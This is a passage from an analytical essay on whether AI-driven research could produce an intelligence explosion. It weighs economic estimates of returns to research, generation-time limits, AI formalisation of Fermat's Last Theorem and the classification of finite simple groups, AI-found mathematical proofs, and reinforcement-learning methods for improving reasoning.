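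The figures for the economy as a whole suggest the opposite. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 3/4 and φ = −1.4, estimated for 1930 to 2015, which gives r of only about 0.3. A loop with returns that low would fade. It still forecasts more than 300 years' worth of technological progress in a decade, because the effective number of AI researchers in its forecast grows about fivefold a year. A workforce that grows that fast for any reason, including the purchase of more chips, can make up for very poor returns. The forecast would be much lower under another formula the paper considers, in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, so that going from a million researchers to a trillion would only double the rate.

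### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gives the fullest case for expecting returns to fall. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. AI researchers might work faster, but they would be drawing on the same stock of possible discoveries, which would still get harder to make.

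Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, that chips are approaching physical limits, and that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting. He also thinks that the singularity is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, pointed out that Turing was only fairly slightly more able than an average person, but that only Turing designed a computer. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. The same objection applies to anyone who assumes that a low return from one period in the history of logic will last forever.

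His argument from performance is the weakest part. Much of it depends on Elo ratings, and a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The argument from bottlenecks is stronger because it does not depend on the choice of scale.

Thorstad is also arguing against a very ambitious claim, a singularity in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are perhaps a thousand times as intelligent as people. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder progress "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know now. His arguments mostly leave open a takeoff that lasts a few years and levels off well short of that singularity. Such a takeoff could still outpace anything in the history of science.

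### Estimates from AI research itself

The most relevant estimates of r come from AI software, because that is where the loop would operate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put r above 1. Chan and colleagues report Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research, which are between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research and r stayed that high, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

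Chan and colleagues list several things that could prevent this. Researchers need computers for experiments as well as for running AI systems, and the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion if the experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more.

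Tadepalli thinks the usual models make a more basic mistake. They treat research effort as a single total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models at OpenAI. In Tadepalli's model, AI must both become able to do a larger share of research tasks and do each task with less computing power. Running more copies of an AI does not help with tasks it cannot do, and a wider range of skills does not help much if there are too few copies to use them.

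His central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. But the plausible range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and an explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. Most of the reducible uncertainty is about how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. His model also leaves out the computers needed for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely.

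Progress in the rest of the economy can add to the feedback from software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which better technology in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years.

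These estimates rest on measurements of both progress and effort over a few years or decades. None of them draws on the history of logic or probability, which covers a much longer period but includes no such measurements.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord thinks most of these models neglect the time it takes to turn one improvement into the next, which he calls the generation time. The first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky uses as an example, shows why it matters. In 1942 each neutron in Enrico Fermi's pile led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If all the neutrons had appeared immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same average of 1.0006.

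A formula like dA/dt = k × A^1.5 assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next, but developers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next one. Ord proves that if these rounds can't become shorter than some fixed minimum, A can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds, though growth can still be faster than exponential. He thinks it plausible that AI will shorten the rounds to their minimum, and that growth will then continue for a while at a very high but steady rate before levelling off.

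He also shows that nobody can prove from a limited stretch of data whether a process will explode, unless they already know the formula it follows. Returns may later cross 1 in either direction. Measurements are still evidence, but they need to be combined with evidence about how short the rounds can get.

Progress can be very fast without accelerating indefinitely. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and then never sped it up again, the world would get a decade of progress every year. At that pace, the work from Pascal to Kolmogorov would take 28 years, and the work from Boole to Turing about nine.

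## What AI systems have shown about improving reasoning

In an idea production function, every discovery adds to a single stock of knowledge, but premises 4 and 5 depend on what kind of discovery an AI system can make. The table separates four kinds of achievement, with examples from the history of probability.

| Achievement | Example from history | Clear example from AI by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
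| Applying a known formal method | Halley's annuity prices | Yes, many |
| Finding a new technique within a field | De Moivre's bell curve | Yes, many |
| Inventing a general method of reasoning | The probability calculus | No |
| Improving the reasoner itself | None in people | Yes, but people devised the training method |

### Applying known methods

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. As with *Principia Mathematica*, the drawback is that someone has to write out all the steps a mathematician would normally skip.

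Mathematicians expected to spend years translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Fermat claimed it around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading a project to translate the proof. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, finished a translation in 11 days. Anthropic reports that they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

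People gave the agents very little mathematical help during those 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents checked one another's statements and caught several false ones early. They also worked faster than planned. On the fifth morning, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening.

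But the agents followed Wiles's argument, built on Lean's main library and adapted 106 files from two human projects. People also organised the work. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built by four researchers, two of them from Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). It keeps a map of which statements depend on which, so each agent can see what to attempt next and reuse what the others have proved. Anthropic reports no controlled comparison, but the episode fits the cultural account of discovery well, because the agents could evidently do the mathematics and needed a better way to share it.

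Buzzard called the result extraordinary but said it tells us nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

People were more involved in a larger project two months later. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, and about 100 mathematicians wrote its proof in some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof into Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, credit 31 people and include the blueprint they gave the agents at the start. The Lean proof departs from the published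 arguments in 34 noteworthy places, and in the most serious case it had to take another route. The project also produced a new result in group theory, so applying a known method can lead to a discovery.

Fifteen people took six years to translate one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, according to *AI写下近百万行代码* (Han, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report. In 2026 a team led from Tsinghua University used AI to translate that theorem and three others in about seven months. Zhou Yuan, a member of the team, said the full classification was still a huge distance away, but Axiom announced its proof less than eight weeks after the report appeared. The six-year project took about 90 times as long as Axiom's 24 days, even though Axiom's proof was far longer. However, the 24 days may not include the time people spent preparing the blueprint.

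Lean can check a proof at once, but people can check a forecast only after the event, so forecasting is a better test of how well AI systems use probability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but in spring 2025 it was 20 points. Metaculus normally scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. On that scale, a 20-point lead means that the professionals gave the actual outcome about 22 per cent more probability than the bots did, and a 0.26-point lead means about a quarter of 1 per cent more.

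The bots took about a year to match some of the best human users of probability, but they have not surpassed them, and they used a method that people invented.

### A new technique for an old problem

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, or eight for two 2-by-2 matrices. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven. You can treat a large matrix as a 2-by-2 grid of smaller ones and use his method again to multiply those. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the total grows as about n^2.81.

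The work needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as a power of n, and the exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach. By 2024 mathematicians had reduced the best known value to about 2.371, and many expected the true answer to be 2. In early October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by an AI model, that the exponent is at most 9/4. On 24 November it published a second proof, showing that the exponent is exactly 9/4. With methods near this limit, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 for the best method of 2024.

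The October proof depends heavily on human work. It combines a new construction for multiplying polynomials with a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s, as Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. Strassen's theory gives a set of measures of a multiplication problem's size, and a limit on all of them is also a limit on the exponent. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, considers the argument a new way to prove such a limit, but notes that it follows a template from a 2026 paper by two human researchers, which OpenAI's manuscript doesn't cite.

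The October proof showed that faster methods exist but did not provide one. By the end of the month, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) had given an explicit method and a more elementary proof of the result. Doğan and colleagues used tools from the 1980s and 1990 to show that the limit holds in every number system of the relevant kind. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that three other researchers proved that this type of argument cannot get below 9/4.

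That left open whether some other type of argument could. The November proof is by contradiction. If a faster method existed, you could use it repeatedly to shrink certain networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. Eventually the networks would be smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no faster method can exist. Lean has checked the value of the exponent.

People therefore posed the question and developed much of the theory, and later made the first result simpler and more useful. Each time, the AI found the decisive step on a problem that specialists had worked on for more than 50 years.

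People contributed even less to the main idea in another case. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding one in time proportional to the size of the network, without using random choices, which settled a question open for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that an OpenAI model had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) cited the result before the end of the month, and credits two OpenAI models in its acknowledgements with helping to develop some of its own proofs.

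Aaronson also describes a case of multiple discovery. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture from the 1970s about how hard a certain algebraic formula is to compute, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The two results give different limits, so the second was not simply a copy. But one company may have already had its proof and published because the other did, so we can't tell from the release times how close together the discoveries were.

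Other people may not be able to use a new technique right away. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and was impossible to read without help from AI. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that people appeared to understand almost none of its proofs. Frege's unfamiliar notation also put off human readers, but another AI system can start using a badly written proof immediately.

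### Looking for a new general method

An invention comparable to probability would have to work in unrelated subjects, lead to better conclusions than people reached without it, and be explicit enough to teach.

Xie's survey is the most systematic search for new ideas in AI mathematics. OpenAI's release covered 372 problems, and Xie examined the proofs for 38 of the best known. An AI system read each proof, picked out up to three devices that seemed important and looked for earlier versions of them. It found many that appear to be new. But the proofs also repeatedly used established theorems in unfamiliar settings. One proof used a 1983 theorem about maps between infinite-dimensional spaces to settle a long-standing question about an infinite group.

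Xie found no new foundational theory comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces, two large frameworks that modern mathematicians have built. Even those are much narrower than probability. The search covered only about a tenth of the problems, and Xie calls the judgements of novelty provisional.

There are several candidates. The code in the Unique Games proof may be the strangest, but so far it has helped with only one kind of problem. Xie used a lemma from another proof, about circuits with three layers, to get a result for circuits with any fixed number of layers. That makes the lemma a reusable technique, but only within the theory of computation. The argument from the November matrix proof might become a general way to show that problems are hard, which would be very valuable in that field but of little use in, say, medicine.

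The long written reasoning that AI models now produce before they answer may be the best candidate for a new general method of reasoning. The models try an approach, check it and go back if it fails. This works in many subjects and has greatly improved their results. But people already reason this way, and nobody has found a new rule in the models' reasoning that a person could learn.

So there is no clear example. This is only weak evidence that the task is hard, partly because people can take a long time to recognise a new method, and OpenAI's proofs were only two months old in early December 2026. Hardly anyone has asked AI systems for such a method either. People had stated all the problems in OpenAI's release before the model solved them. Probability did grow out of a stated problem about dividing stakes, but its inventors had to notice that the answer had wider uses.

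### How AI models learned to reason better

AI systems have become better reasoners. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI did not publish its training method in detail, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did so for its own model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025.

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good results. The model attempts the same mathematics problem several times, and another program checks the final answers. Each attempt gets a reward r, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one in the simplest case. The training program then compares it with the rest of the group:

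advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The program adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

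DeepSeek trained a model with rewards that depended only on the final answer and its format. The model had seen no worked examples of reasoning in its later training. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. It also began to write longer answers and go back over its steps, although neither was directly rewarded.

In the flight-booking experiment, the models learned from a program that already reasoned correctly. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise a correct answer, so it can improve a model's reasoning even when nobody can describe better reasoning. Because it depends on checking answers, it works best in mathematics and programming, and it is harder to use on questions whose answers nobody can check.

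Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that, with enough attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the trained ones. This suggests that training mostly made the models use existing abilities more reliably. But *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that after much longer training, a model could solve some problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had.

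Later methods also automate the choice of problems. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Absolute Zero, in which a model invents its own reasoning tasks and checks the answers by running code. In R-Zero, one copy of a model learns to set problems and another learns to solve them, though people devised both this procedure and Absolute Zero.

Liu and colleagues describe self-improvement with a simple formula:

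X_(k+1) = I_k(X_k; Φ_k)

Here X_k is what the process improves in round k, Φ_k is the feedback, and I_k is the improver, the mechanism that proposes and selects changes. In reinforcement learning, X is the model's weights, Φ is the result of the check, and I is the training procedure. The weights get better in every round, but the training procedure usually stays the same. Recursive self-improvement requires the improver to get better too. Liu and colleagues stress that an agent can become better at its tasks without becoming better at improving agents.

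Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction. They conclude that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve, and that most automatic improvement loops soon stop making progress. However, much of their evidence comes from methods of 2023 and 2024 in which models criticised their own answers without an outside check. A stronger example of self-improvement is the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps the resulting versions. Its score on a test of real software repairs rose from 20 to 50 per cent. But the model inside it did not change, and Zhang and colleagues note that it still relied on tests that people had designed.

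### AI systems as AI researchers

An AI system can also help the people who build its successor. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

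A success rate of 46 per cent is still low for longer projects. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row, the tasks are independent, and each must succeed the first time because nobody corrects mistakes, agents would complete it about 2 per cent of the time. At the March rate, the figure would have been about 0.06 per cent. Doubling the success rate for single tasks makes success at the whole project 32 times as likely, so agents could become useful for long projects quite suddenly.

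METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

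A doubling is far less than the factor of 50 that Yudkowsky guessed. If AI had doubled the pace of work on probability and never increased it further, getting from Pascal to Kolmogorov would have taken about 140 years instead of 279. But people still do much of the research at Anthropic and have to wait for training runs, and the factor may keep rising.

These measurements matter for premise 5, which says that improved reasoning is a main driver of takeoff. The premise looks right in the sense that training has made models better reasoners, and without that they could do much less research. But monitoring a training run or writing code doesn't require a new way to weigh evidence. Progress at Anthropic has sped up without any known invention comparable to probability. If many copies of these models can keep speeding up progress, takeoff can happen before anyone makes such an invention.

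### Compressed work or inherited methods

One reading of this evidence is that AI does intellectual work far faster than people did in the past. AI systems have made their greatest progress on work that needs only thought, as did most of the work that produced logic and probability. They have taken days to translate proofs that people expected to spend years on, and have settled questions that specialists had left open for decades. On this reading, premise 4 is wrong because an AI system inventing the next reasoning method would not face the limits that slowed people down.

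The other reading is that these systems have become very fast at using what people gave them. They started with existing mathematics and, in nearly every case, a clearly stated problem and a way to check whether they had solved it. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company's model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and solved or made progress on 372 (about 9 per cent). That is a lot for so little human effort, but people had already decided which questions were worth asking, and a system that answers questions quickly may still overlook ones that nobody has asked.

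The evidence for compression is strong where problems are well specified. Whether it extends to inventing methods is largely untested, but researchers could test this by training a model only on text written before a discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested doing this for general relativity with a model whose training data stop in 1911. Too little text survives from before 1654 to train a capable model to rediscover probability, but a model trained on text from before 1925 would be more practical. Researchers could give it records from farm experiments, ask how to make such experiments more reliable and see whether it suggests assigning treatments at random. They would have to keep all later text out of the training data and avoid hinting at the answer. If the model succeeded within days, that would be strong evidence that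 AI can compress the invention of methods too.

A new method from a current system would be even better evidence, provided it helped people or models other than its inventor. A forecasting tournament could measure this by teaching the method to half the forecasters, much as the American tournament did with its short tutorial.

The opposite result would take longer to establish. Developers would have to have many capable systems look for new general methods, with plenty of computing power and some freedom to choose their own questions. If after several years the systems had found only variations on known methods, while still getting faster at solving problems they were given, that would be good evidence that the ideas themselves are hard to find. Tartaglia and Cardano's failure to solve the problem of points is similar evidence from human history.
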